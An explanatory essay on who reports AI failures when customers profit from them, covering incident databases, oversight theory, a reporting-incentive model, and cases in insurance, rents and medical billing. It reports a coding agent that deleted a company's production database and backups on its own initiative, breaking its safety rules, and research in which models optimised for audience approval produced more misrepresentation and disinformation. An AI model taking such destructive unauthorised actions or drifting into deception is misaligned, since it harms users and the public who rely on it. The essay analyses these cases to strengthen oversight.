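# Who reports an AI model's failures when its customers profit from them

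## How a model's failure comes to be reported

AI incident reporting means collecting reports of harm that AI systems have caused or nearly caused, and passing them to someone who can act on them. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have well-established incident reporting systems. Engineers use the reports to find out why something went wrong, and regulators use them to hold companies to account. The practice is newer for AI. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) found that eight of the nine safety-critical US industries they studied have reporting systems that go beyond independent databases. General-purpose AI, meaning models that serve many different tasks, still depends largely on volunteers who collect news stories, supplemented by a few recent laws.

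Most of these arrangements rely on somebody to report the failure. Whether anybody does depends on who notices it and what they stand to gain or lose by reporting it.

### A customer who complains

In April 2026 PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database in about nine seconds. An AI coding agent, a program that does multi-step programming work by itself, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a problem with its login credentials. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent then deleted a storage volume "entirely on its own initiative". The volume was hosted by a company called Railway, and deleting it removed the live database and the backups stored with it. Leib (2026) reported for ABC News, in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that three months of reservations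 disappeared.

In this case, Anthropic is the developer, because it trained the model, Claude Opus 4.6, and supplies it to others. Cursor, which built its coding tool on that model, is the deployer, the business that uses a model in its own service. PocketOS is the user, because it gave the agent instructions and received the output. An affected party is anyone who bears the effects of a model's output, whether or not they use the model. PocketOS was one, and so were the car rental firms that could not see their bookings for more than 30 hours, though they had never chosen to use Claude. A customer is anyone who pays for or uses the model's service, so both Cursor and PocketOS are customers.

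Incident records differ in how they label the companies involved. On its *PocketOS* page, the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that volunteers help to fill, lists Anthropic and Cursor's maker Anysphere as developers and PocketOS as the deployer. Comparing records therefore requires checking which companies each label refers to.

Advertisers are also customers wherever a developer sells advertising, though they had no part in the PocketOS case. OpenAI began selling ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, and by October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns there, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) explains that the money helps keep a free version of ChatGPT open. Advertisers therefore help pay for a service that other people use, and their interests can differ from those of the users.

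Crane complained publicly in a post on X that drew more than 6.8 million views. Railway's chief executive contacted him and restored the data within 30 minutes, and the company then changed the part of its system that had allowed the deletion to happen without a delay. Crane could also show what had happened, because the agent listed the safety rules it had broken when he asked it to explain itself, according to the Euronews article *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026).

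The conditions for a complaint were unusually good. Crane both saw the failure and was hurt by it, he knew at once that an AI system was responsible, and nobody in the supply chain profited from leaving the fault in place. Railway could even use the failure to promote Guardrails, a product it was about to announce. Crane also lost little by complaining, and he told ABC News that he would go on using AI every day.

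### Incidents, near misses and profitable failures

An incident is an event in which a model's behaviour harmed someone, and a near miss is one in which it could have but did not. If Railway's delay on deletions had covered the agent's command, PocketOS would have kept its data and the event would have been a near miss.

Usage also varies here. Wei and Heim call both kinds of event "incidents" and use "issue" for a flaw that has not yet led to any event. The AI Incident Database also includes near harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that separates incidents from "hazards", which could plausibly lead to incidents. The monitor's software-written entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), counts the deletion as an incident because the harm had already happened.

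A profitable failure is harmful model behaviour that benefits at least one customer. Suppose a health insurer uses a model to screen claims, and the model wrongly rejects some valid ones. The insurer pays out less and the patients bear the loss. The insurer is a beneficiary, a party that is better off while the failure continues, even if it didn't ask for the errors or know about them.

In the insurer's case, nobody planned the harm, but the model's mistakes happen to benefit the business paying for it. This differs from the PocketOS deletion, a malfunction that every customer involved wanted to end. It also differs from misuse, where a user deliberately uses the model to do harm, as in a $25.6 million financial scam that Wei and Heim cite.

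Failures that customers profit from can overlap with misuse and with failures that harm customers. If the insurer notices after three months that rejections are too high and leaves the model alone, its conduct is close to misuse, even though the model has not changed. A scam can be both misuse and a failure if the model should have refused the scammer's request. Gains can also turn into losses. Wrongful rejections may make one year's accounts look better and bring lawsuits the next, which gives the insurer its own reasons to want the errors found. A failure can also suit an advertiser but annoy users, who then still have a reason to complain.

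Asking who can see a failure, and which of those people benefit while it lasts, is therefore a better way to find failures than looking at motive, which is a poor guide.

### Six filters between a harm and a public record

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters. Even a failure that everybody hates must pass all six. Mengesha and colleagues do not say who controls each filter. That depends on who gains from the failure, so the table compares PocketOS with the imagined insurer.

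| Filter | What has to happen | PocketOS | Does the insurer control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and is detectable | The service went down | Partly |
| Attribution | Someone recognises the harm as an AI failure | The agent's own output described the deletion | Partly |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | Crane wrote a 30-hour timeline and kept the agent's output | Largely |
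| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | Crane posted on X and journalists followed | Largely |
| Capture | A database picks up the report | The OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database both did | No |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | Harm had happened and an AI system had plainly caused it | No |

The insurer has the most control in the middle of the reporting process. It holds the claim files and the model's outputs, and it decides how long to keep them and, unless a law or a court intervenes, who sees them. A patient can show a rejection letter to a journalist, but one letter is weak evidence about a model.

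That weakness starts with detection. A patient sees a single decision and cannot tell frequent mistaken rejections from bad luck, because the pattern shows up in the insurer's totals and not in one case. Attributing the failure to a model is also hard, since the letter may not mention that one was involved. But the insurer does not fully control detection or attribution. A doctor who treats many of the patients it covers might notice the pattern, and so might a lawyer with several similar clients.

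The people who run the databases decide capture and scope. A beneficiary has no say in these decisions and little need of one, because editors cannot capture a failure that nobody has reported. Scope can still make a profitable failure less likely to be recorded. The AI Incident Database collects discrete incidents, whereas a long run of small wrong decisions has no obvious date or single victim. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that marks down the residents of certain postcodes. No claimant has the money to pursue it, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

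Other beneficiaries have less control than a deployer over whether a failure is reported. An advertiser may gain from a chatbot's slanted answer without having a record of the conversation. A user who gains from a failure can keep quiet about it, but the developer or deployer may have a copy of the conversation. The developer often has the technical means to look for failures, but it also earns fees from the customers who profit from them.

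An incident must pass all six filters to reach a public record, so a beneficiary who controls one or two can keep most incidents out. In an invented example where nine incidents in ten pass each filter, about 53 per cent (0.9⁶) reach the record. If a beneficiary cuts disclosure to one in twenty and the other five filters stay the same, the share falls to about 3 per cent (0.9⁵ × 0.05). The database would work as before, and its editors could not tell from their own entries that incidents were being withheld.

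### Where reports end up

A reporting channel is a route by which news of a failure reaches someone who can act on it. The nearest is usually the company's own inbox, which receives help-desk tickets and complaint emails. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) leaves these out because it counts only reports to an independent outside body. Regulators receive the reports that companies must make by law and, in some sectors, voluntary reports from individuals. Public incident databases collect cases for anyone to read. In 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Courts hear cases when someone has the evidence and money to sue. The press reports failures itself, and its articles are also the main source for both large databases, which tilts the databases towards sudden and dramatic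 events.

Reports in these places can share a single source. The PocketOS case appears in news reports and in two databases, but all of these accounts go back to one man's post, so counting them would overstate the number of sources.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

Political scientists studied this problem long before AI companies faced it. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the United States Congress oversees government agencies, summarised here from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies, sending people into the field and holding hearings. This is centralised, active and costly. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up a system that lets citizens and interest groups watch the agencies on its behalf, and responds when one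 of them reports a problem.

McCubbins and Schwartz thought fire alarms were the more efficient method, and they made a good case. Outsiders do the work of watching, and an agency that expects an alarm may behave better in advance, so Congress can be in control even when it looks idle.

The same division applies to AI. In complaint-driven detection, the fire alarm, a company or regulator learns of failures only when someone chooses to report them. In active detection, the police patrol, it looks for failures itself by sampling, testing or inspection. Complaint-driven detection is attractive to a developer whose model runs inside thousands of other companies' products, and with PocketOS it worked within days.

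A fire alarm works only if the person next to it wants to pull it. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, call that person the sentinel, and they draw on a 2003 analysis by the economist Canice Prendergast of what happens when the sentinel has a stake in the result. Students complain about unexpectedly low grades but not unexpectedly high ones. An agency's clients likewise complain when it refuses them a benefit, but not when it grants one by mistake. A supervisor who relies on complaints therefore hears only about errors that hurt the people complaining. If the insurer is the developer's sentinel, the developer may well hear about every bad claim the model paid and none of the good claims it refused.

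Relying on patients instead raises a different problem. Cameron and Gordon's work on elections finds that alarms from a challenger, who wants the incumbent's job, can be very informative if voters can check the information with almost no effort. Otherwise the accused can dismiss the alarm as fake. Crane's alarm was easy to check because Railway could see the deletion in its own systems. A patient's complaint that a model misjudged a claim is harder to check, because someone has to reopen a medical file, and the insurer holds much of what is in it. Alarms may also be ignored if there are too many of them. Cameron and Gordon describe research on courts in which a judge whose views are too extreme objects to so many rulings that the higher court stops listening. A complaints team may also stop listening if it receives thousands of messages from people who disliked a correct decision.

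Police patrols do not depend on anyone being willing to report a failure. In October 2025 OpenAI published figures from its own examination of ChatGPT conversations, and Mengesha and colleagues use them in a case study. About 0.15 per cent of the people active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users by December, so that share would be well over a million people. OpenAI also graded how its models responded in these difficult conversations. Mengesha and colleagues interpret the results as a fall in undesired responses from about 60 per cent before August 2025 to about 8 per cent by the end of the year.

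Complaints very likely could not have produced those figures, because a person in that state may not recognise a bad answer and may not want to report one. OpenAI could produce them because it had the conversations. An outsider who wants to run the same check must first get the data from OpenAI, which also decides what to grade and what to publish.

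## Listing who gains, who loses and who can see the failure

A company or regulator that relies on complaints can predict which failures it is unlikely to hear about by drawing up a table for each possible failure. Each row covers a party that the failure helps or hurts. The columns record what the party gains, what it loses, whether it can see the failure, whether it can tell that the model was the cause, and where it could report the problem.

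### The parties to a tax error

Suppose a software company builds a tax assistant on a developer's model and sells subscriptions to people who prepare their own tax returns. The assistant overstates deductions, so a typical customer pays $400 less tax than the law requires. The tax office sometimes sends a corrected bill with a penalty, but so rarely that the expected loss is only $40 per customer.

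| Party | Gains | Loses | Can it see the failure? | Can it tell that the model caused it? | Where it could report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer using the assistant | $400 in tax | $40 on average | Sees the deduction, but rarely that it is wrong | Yes, after spotting the error | Software company, tax office |
| Software company (deployer) | Subscriptions from people who like the results | Refunds and lawsuits if the error comes out | Yes, in its totals | Yes | Developer, tax office |
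| Its staff | Little beyond a secure job | Little | Some can | Yes | Managers, tax office |
| Developer | Fees from the software company | Trust, and perhaps lawsuits | Only if it can read the outputs or runs tests | Yes | Software company, tax office |
| Rival software company | Nothing | Customers who leave for bigger savings | Yes, by trying the assistant | Yes | Tax office, press |
| Tax office | Nothing | Unpaid tax | Yes, when it audits returns | Only if it knows which software produced them | Can act itself |
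| Other taxpayers | Nothing | A tiny amount each | No | No | Nowhere, in practice |

Rough figures are enough to begin with, because what matters most is whether each party gains more than it loses. In this case the customers, the software company and the developer probably all do. The developer never deals with taxpayers, but its revenue comes from the software company, which makes its money from people who like paying less tax. If the developer corrects the model and the savings shrink, the software company may switch to another developer.

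Nobody in this table is well placed to complain. Other taxpayers lose money but cannot see the failure. The tax office has a strong reason to act but would have to search for the failure. The rival is losing customers and can test the assistant, but it can also respond by making its own assistant more generous.

People who lose are easy to leave out of the table, especially if they never chose to deal with an AI system. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, sorted the victims in 962 entries from the AI Incident Database into eight groups, which make a useful checklist. The groups are users, the general public, prominent people, vulnerable people, employees, organisations, nature and "participants", who encounter an AI system in the course of doing something else, such as applying for a job.

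The column for who can see the failure often has fewer entries than expected. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that signs of harm are scattered among developers, cloud providers and the companies whose products use a model, so no single organisation sees them all. When harm is spread thinly over many people, developers and deployers may be unable to detect it. Discovery then depends entirely on reports from the people affected, and Sidhu and colleagues found little work on how to help the public report harm.

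People can see a failure without recognising it. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) note in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a proposal for a US system of reporting AI harms, that reports are useful only if the people making them can tell when a reportable event has happened. A taxpayer who sees an overly generous deduction, for example, will usually take it for good advice.

### When a witness reports

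Call anyone who has seen and recognised the failure a witness. A witness who weighs only their own gains and losses will report when

q(L − G) + R + dF > c

where:

- q is the chance that the report leads to a fix
- L is the witness's own loss from the failure
- G is the gain the witness gives up if someone fixes it
- R is any reward for reporting
- d is the chance that someone discovers the witness's silence
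- F is the penalty for that silence
- c is the cost of reporting, including time, legal risk and possible retaliation.

A fix spares the witness the loss L but also ends the gain G, so a report with a chance q of leading to a fix is worth q(L − G) on average. Reporting may also earn a reward, and it avoids the penalty for keeping quiet, which is dF on average. The witness reports if these three amounts add up to more than c.

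Suppose a customer notices that the tax assistant's deductions are wrong, and that G is $400 and L is $40. Suppose also that a report has an even chance of leading to a fix, takes $5 worth of time and earns no reward, and that the penalty for knowingly keeping quiet is $1,000. The prospect of a fix is then worth 0.5 × ($40 − $400), or −$180, to the customer. The customer reports only if 1,000d − 180 is greater than 5, so d, the chance of discovery, must exceed 18.5 per cent.

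| Change to the example | Chance of discovery above which the customer reports |
|---|---|
| None | 18.5% |
| Reporting costs nothing | 18.0% |
| A report always leads to a fix | 36.5% |
| A $100 reward | 8.5% |
| A $5,000 penalty for silence | 3.7% |
| The customer gains $100 instead of $400 | 3.5% |

Easier forms and anonymity cannot by themselves get a beneficiary to report a failure. When G is larger than L, the prospect of a fix counts against reporting. Without a reward or penalty, the left side of the condition is then negative, and even the easiest form cannot reduce the burden of reporting below zero. These measures can change the decision only when a reward or penalty already makes up for nearly all of the lost gain.

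Much current work nevertheless goes into lowering c. *FLARE-AI* (2026) presents an open-source system for reporting AI flaws, developed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among others, with few required questions. This should help people who want a failure fixed but give up halfway through a long form, whereas the tax customer does not want it fixed. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) includes the option of paying for reports that prove true. This would raise R instead, but with no penalty for silence, the tax customer would need more than $185 to report the failure.

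The example also implies that the better a reporting channel works, the more a customer who profits from a failure stands to lose by reporting it. If every report led to a fix, the chance of discovery would have to be about twice as high to make the customer report.

The condition leaves out the possibility that discovery ends the gain as well as bringing a penalty. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) includes this in a similar model, where someone submits a misleading account of a decision that breaks the rules. If a check exposes the account, that person loses the expected benefit and also pays a penalty. Applying the same idea to the tax customer lowers the threshold from 18.5 to about 13.6 per cent, because a customer who stays silent could still lose the $400. Inspection therefore discourages silence somewhat more than the basic formula suggests.

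A failure is also harder to keep quiet when it has many witnesses. In the game in *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (2026), one report is enough to stop an unsafe task. If each of 100 tax customers had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would be about 63 per cent. But a software company may well ignore a single message saying its deductions are too generous, particularly as it gains from them too.

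A witness who would welcome a fix may also fail to report. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) models banks that share information about money laundering. A bank in this model may understate the risks it sees and rely on the others to catch the criminals. In the condition, q is the difference this one report makes, which is close to zero if somebody else will probably report anyway. Even a small burden is then enough to keep the witness quiet. Easier forms do help here, because the witness doesn't gain from the failure.

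### Common interest risks

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, reaches a similar conclusion. It cites evidence that people often fail to report even when the rules require it, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. It suggests that reporting systems may work better for "common interest risks", where the people who would have to report also want the problem dealt with. The loss of PocketOS's database was such a risk, since L was far larger than G for everyone who knew about it. The tax error is not, because G is larger than L for most of the people who see it.

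Bommasani and colleagues add that safe harbours, which protect people from punishment for reporting, or other incentives could make reporting systems more effective. Gailmard and colleagues argue this more fully. (Three of the four also worked on the California report, so the two are not independent opinions.) They expect companies to keep quiet if disclosure could bring lawsuits, closer attention from regulators, a damaged reputation or an advantage for competitors. A reporting system must therefore be "incentive compatible", meaning that participants find it in their interest to report honestly.

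They propose three kinds of remedy. A safe harbour would shield a company that reports promptly and openly, provided it had not been wilfully negligent. Anonymous or confidential channels would protect the identity of whoever reports. Companies that take part could also receive benefits such as pooled industry data, comparisons with their competitors or technical help.

Safe harbours and confidentiality mainly lower c. Shared data is a reward, so it raises R, but it would have to be worth more than the gain a beneficiary gives up by reporting. A safe harbour can reduce G only if reporting the tax error would mean repaying the savings from earlier years, which the safe harbour could let the customer keep. The customer would still give up the $400 they hope to save next year.

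Gailmard and colleagues' example of a successful reporting system fits this analysis. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US aviation regulator, and pilots who report to it get some protection against losing their licences. This reduces the fear of punishment that discourages reporting. But pilots also gain little from leaving a hazard in place, and will be on board if it causes a crash. The protection would probably achieve much less with witnesses who profit from the hazard.

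Gailmard and colleagues accept that voluntary systems can miss many events even with protection from liability. They would therefore make reporting compulsory for the main AI developers and leave it voluntary for others.

A more direct way to reduce G is to correct a failure for all competitors at once. A software company that is the only one to correct its deductions may lose customers to more generous rivals. If every company has to correct them in the same month, customers gain nothing by switching.

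### Garages that pass dirty cars

The best evidence on how competition for customers affects this kind of failure comes from car inspections. New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions and sets the price of a test, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. The car owner wants a pass and the garage wants the owner's future repair business, while the harm falls on people who breathe the exhaust. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010.

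The researchers counted the other garages within 0.2 miles of each garage, roughly two city blocks, and compared pass rates. Their model allowed for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood and year of the test. Each extra competitor was associated with a rise of about 0.09 percentage points in the pass rate. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so the rise is equivalent to a little over one in every hundred failures becoming a pass.

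Busy areas could have higher pass rates for reasons other than lenient testing, so Bennett and colleagues looked for cases where competition should make no difference. Garages that serve only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a university or a police department, cannot lose customers to competitors, and they were no more lenient when other garages were nearby. The effect of competition also nearly vanished for cars from 2001 onwards, whose tests were harder to cheat by clearing the fault codes from the car's computer. It was also close to zero for luxury cars, whose owners are less inclined to shop around. New garages, which most needed customers, responded to competition more strongly than established ones.

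Garages had good reason to be lenient, because an owner whose car failed was 11 per cent less likely to come back the next year. Bennett and colleagues estimate that competition accounted for at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years. They caution that they cannot definitively call the relationship causal, since garages choose where to open, but the checks on fleet garages and newer cars make innocent explanations much less likely.

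Owners whose cars passed improperly, like students with unexpectedly high grades, had little reason to complain. But New York carried out nearly 7,000 inspections of its garages in 2010, some undercover. These inspections and consumer complaints led to 66 revoked licences and 109 suspensions. Garages showed a pattern of leniency even though they ran a real risk of being caught.

Like the garage, an AI developer has paying customers who can leave. The comparison is imperfect because a garage has little to offer in an emissions test except the result, while businesses choose a model for many reasons, including speed and price. El and Zou (2025) offer more direct evidence in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that a simulated audience would prefer. A separate model then checked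 the text for harmful content.

Harmful content rose in nine out of ten comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. With one training method, Llama's sales pitches won about 56 per cent of contests against the untrained version's, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent. Real people also preferred the trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 choices. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, but in Llama's posts it fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent.

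These models are small and old, and their customers were mostly simulated, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. The results do show that a profitable failure can arise without anyone asking for it. A seller using the trained Llama model would see better sales and might never notice the extra false claims.

### Liability, reputation and conscience

A beneficiary may still report for reasons the simple tax example leaves out, such as fear of lawsuits. If the software company expects customers or the tax office to sue, its L rises, perhaps above its G. But this threat depends on somebody finding and proving the failure, and judging by the table, few people could. El and Zou make a similar point about deceptive marketing and disinformation, whose harms fall mainly on the public unless a court holds the company responsible.

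Liability also gives a company a reason not to report. A report is a written admission that the company knew about the problem, so the threat of a lawsuit raises c along with L. The company can avoid both by fixing the error without reporting it. Its own customers' returns would then be correct, but other companies using the same model would not learn about the error.

A business's reputation depends on whose opinion matters to it. A garage known for passing every car at inspection has an excellent reputation among car owners, who are its paying customers. The public may disapprove, but there is only weak evidence that this makes AI companies more forthcoming. The AI Incident Database began recording official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, and Richards and colleagues report that only 5.8 per cent of new incidents had one. Many incidents where a large technology company both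 developed and deployed the system drew few or no responses.

Responding to a published incident is different from reporting one voluntarily, and companies may have acted without saying so. Still, these failures were already in the news, when the pressure on a company's reputation should be near its highest. A company is under less pressure over a failure that nobody has heard of. Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that organisations get more substantial responses than individual users do, which is discouraging for the people a profitable failure is likely to harm.

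Some customers will surely report out of conscience even when it costs them money. In the tax example, a customer who would pay more than $185 to avoid feeling dishonest will report even with no reward or penalty. How many customers feel this way depends on the harm. Thanassoulis (2022), a theoretical study of competition and misconduct, shows that markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response. Refusing to pay for a named patient's operation may well provoke one, but an overstated deduction probably will not, because its cost is spread over millions of taxpayers. Conscience also won't lead a customer to report a deduction they believe is correct.

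### Staff who do not share the gain

An organisation may profit from a failure even when its employees do not. Bennett and colleagues report that emissions inspectors are paid almost entirely by the hour and that undercover investigations have found few bribes to individual inspectors, so the inspectors had little to gain personally from passing dirty cars. Yet earlier research found that inspectors who moved to a different garage adopted its pass rate, which suggests that the garage set the level of leniency and its staff complied.

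Managers and colleagues can pressure an employee without offering a share of the profits. An employee of the tax software company might gain almost nothing from the overstated deductions and still risk their career by reporting them. In the condition, their G is close to zero and their c is very large. Anonymity and protection from retaliation can therefore persuade an employee to report even though they do little to persuade the employer, so the table needs a separate row for staff.

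## Checking businesses that gain from the model's errors

A deployer that earns more or spends less because of a model's errors rarely meets the condition for reporting them, so someone else has to check for them. Three cases from US health insurance, housing and medical billing show who checked and which records they needed.

### nH Predict and nursing home care

Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme for people aged 65 and over. The government pays the insurer a set amount per member, so the insurer keeps what it does not spend on care. Nursing facility stays after hospital treatment are expensive. Several insurers hire naviHealth, which belongs to the insurer UnitedHealth, to handle requests for these stays. naviHealth's nH Predict tool estimates how long each patient will need to stay.

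In March 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news outlet, reported on Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder. An algorithm predicted that she could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, according to the article on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

The insurer saved the cost of each further day of care, while Walter lost care and her nursing home lost income. Walter saw only her own case, but nursing home staff see one patient after another lose cover, and the home loses money each time. Goldsmith Awards' *Denied by AI* reports that STAT's investigation started with a tip from an employee at a small nursing home. Staff at naviHealth then described practices that outsiders could not see. The company aimed to keep stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm projected,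 and employees who departed from the projections risked dismissal, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*. Yet the AI Incident Database's *Report 2842* links STAT's article to a single incident, the end of one elderly woman's cover.

The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations later obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by its majority staff, shows that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9 per cent of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. The company was automating its reviews over the same period. In a 2021 test of one automated model, reviews became faster and refusals rose. According to the minutes, this was because the model found evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That may be right. The rise alone does not show whether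 the earlier approvals or the later refusals were mistaken.

In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to correct bad denials early, or to deny care mainly to patients it expects not to appeal.

Few people object when an insurer refuses a request. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the health department's internal watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, examined requests for nursing facility admission that 19 insurers received in June 2024. The insurers refused 12 per cent of the requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 per cent of those refusals, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of the ones appealed. NaviHealth handled half of the requests and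 refused 14 per cent of them, while insurers that handled requests themselves refused 11 per cent. The figures cover admissions, not decisions to end a stay, and do not show which refusals involved nH Predict.

AHIP, the insurers' trade association, replied that the watchdog had ignored the reasons for refusals, which include missing paperwork, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. UnitedHealth's Optum division says nH Predict only helps inform families and care providers about a patient's likely needs, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan, according to the same outlet's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

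The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota has not yet decided the case, which patients and their families filed in November 2023. The judge dismissed several claims but let them argue that UnitedHealth broke its contractual promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a September 2026 deadline for the patients' expert evidence. In August, the two sides were still disputing a defence that UnitedHealth wanted to add, and the patients had not yet asked the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026).

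### RealPage and apartment rents

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. For years the software used private lease data from competing landlords as well as the customer's own. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, drew wide attention to this in October 2022. It found a Seattle neighbourhood where ten property managers ran 70 per cent of the apartments, and all ten used RealPage's software.

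Landlords who used RealPage's pricing software stood to collect higher rents from tenants, and RealPage collected fees. A tenant knows their own rent but not what it would have been without the software. Landlords knew much more but had no reason to complain. The US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024. Their complaint quotes a landlord who liked the product because it used other subscribers' data and who added, "That's classic price fixing." White House economists estimated that year that pricing algorithms cost tenants in buildings that used them an average of about $70 a month. Gailmard and colleagues list price-fixing in rental markets among the harms alleged in recent lawsuits over AI.

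In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement, which needed a judge's approval. RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to set current rents, train its models only on lease data at least 12 months old, and accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. It had always said that landlords were free to reject its recommendations.

This failure would be hard to find by checking individual rent recommendations, because each one could look reasonable. The software's design is better evidence. The settlement requires RealPage to remove or redesign features that limited price decreases, and an inspector could have looked for such features without knowing the correct rent for any apartment.

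### Billing codes from AI-written notes

AI documentation tools listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note, and some also suggest billing codes. A more complex visit or an additional diagnosis usually brings in more money, so a clinic gains if the tool overstates either one. A Medicare Advantage insurer can gain too, because the government pays it more for sicker members. The developer can advertise that the tool pays for itself. Taxpayers cover much of the cost, and patients are unlikely to study the codes.

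There is less evidence on AI tools here than in the other two cases, but billing disputes without AI show how strong the temptation to overcharge is. In August 2026, the home health company Monogram Health agreed to pay $2.4 million to settle allegations that it inflated diagnosis codes and so overcharged Medicare (Mukherjee, 2026, *Monogram Health to pay $2.4M to settle Medicare Advantage upcoding allegations*).

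A business may also stop checking for errors once it knows what the checks will find. Two UnitedHealth shareholders allege that the company shut down an internal audit of its Medicare billing (Hughes, 2026, *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years*). The audit had allegedly found $200 million in unsupported diagnoses (Potter, 2026, *UnitedHealth Shareholder Lawsuit*). The shareholders, a Swedish asset manager and Rhode Island's public pension fund, are suing on the company's behalf. They would have shared in any profit from the billing, but they also lose money if it damages the company.

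AI makes such billing harder to check. Higher codes can be correct, because busy doctors leave out work they have done, and a tool that records that work will properly raise the bill. Auditors usually compare the code with the written note, but that comparison means little when the same tool produced both, because an overstated note will support an overstated code. The inspector needs the recording of the visit or another independent account of it, but the clinic may have deleted the recording once the doctor signed the note.

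### Training a model on what sells

A deployer can end up with profitable errors by keeping whichever version of a model brings in more money. El and Zou reproduced that process in their experiment. Their models wrote two messages about each product, candidate or news story. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people with different biographies, who each commented on both messages and chose one. The models then trained on the message that most of these simulated people chose. In the version of the method shown below, the models also learned to predict the comments.

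| Model and task | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
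| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Each row compares one model before and after the same training. El and Zou's abstract instead pairs some gains with a rise in deception from a different model or training method, so its headline figures are best not used.

Repeated checks of Qwen's social media posts gave nearly the same answer, but the small rise in flagged sales pitches from Llama is doubtful. The checking model examined 1,024 pitches three times and flagged 18, 26 and 26 before training and 28, 26 and 26 afterwards, so most of the apparent rise comes from one low count. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but hardly sold any better.

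A simulated audience can show that rewarding popularity is sometimes enough to increase deception, but not how often a real business would deceive people. El and Zou repeated the work with an audience described only by traits such as age, education and income. Misrepresentation and populist language still rose, but election disinformation stayed about the same on average. The harm therefore depends partly on how the researchers describe the audience.

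Real customers can also return a product, read reviews or sue. In the test with real people, participants said which description would make them more likely to buy, so nobody could discover a false claim after paying. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may punish fabrications, which could reduce the problem. Still, a deployer that chooses between versions of a model by comparing sales should also count each version's false claims.

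### Testing whether errors favour the deployer

An inspector should begin with a random sample of all the deployer's decisions, including those nobody has complained about. The inspector must draw the sample, since a deployer could leave out awkward files. Comparing the deployer's list with an outside record, such as the requests hospitals sent, also helps show whether any decisions are missing. Independent experts then judge each case from the original evidence without knowing what the tool or the deployer concluded. The number of cases needed depends on how common the errors are.

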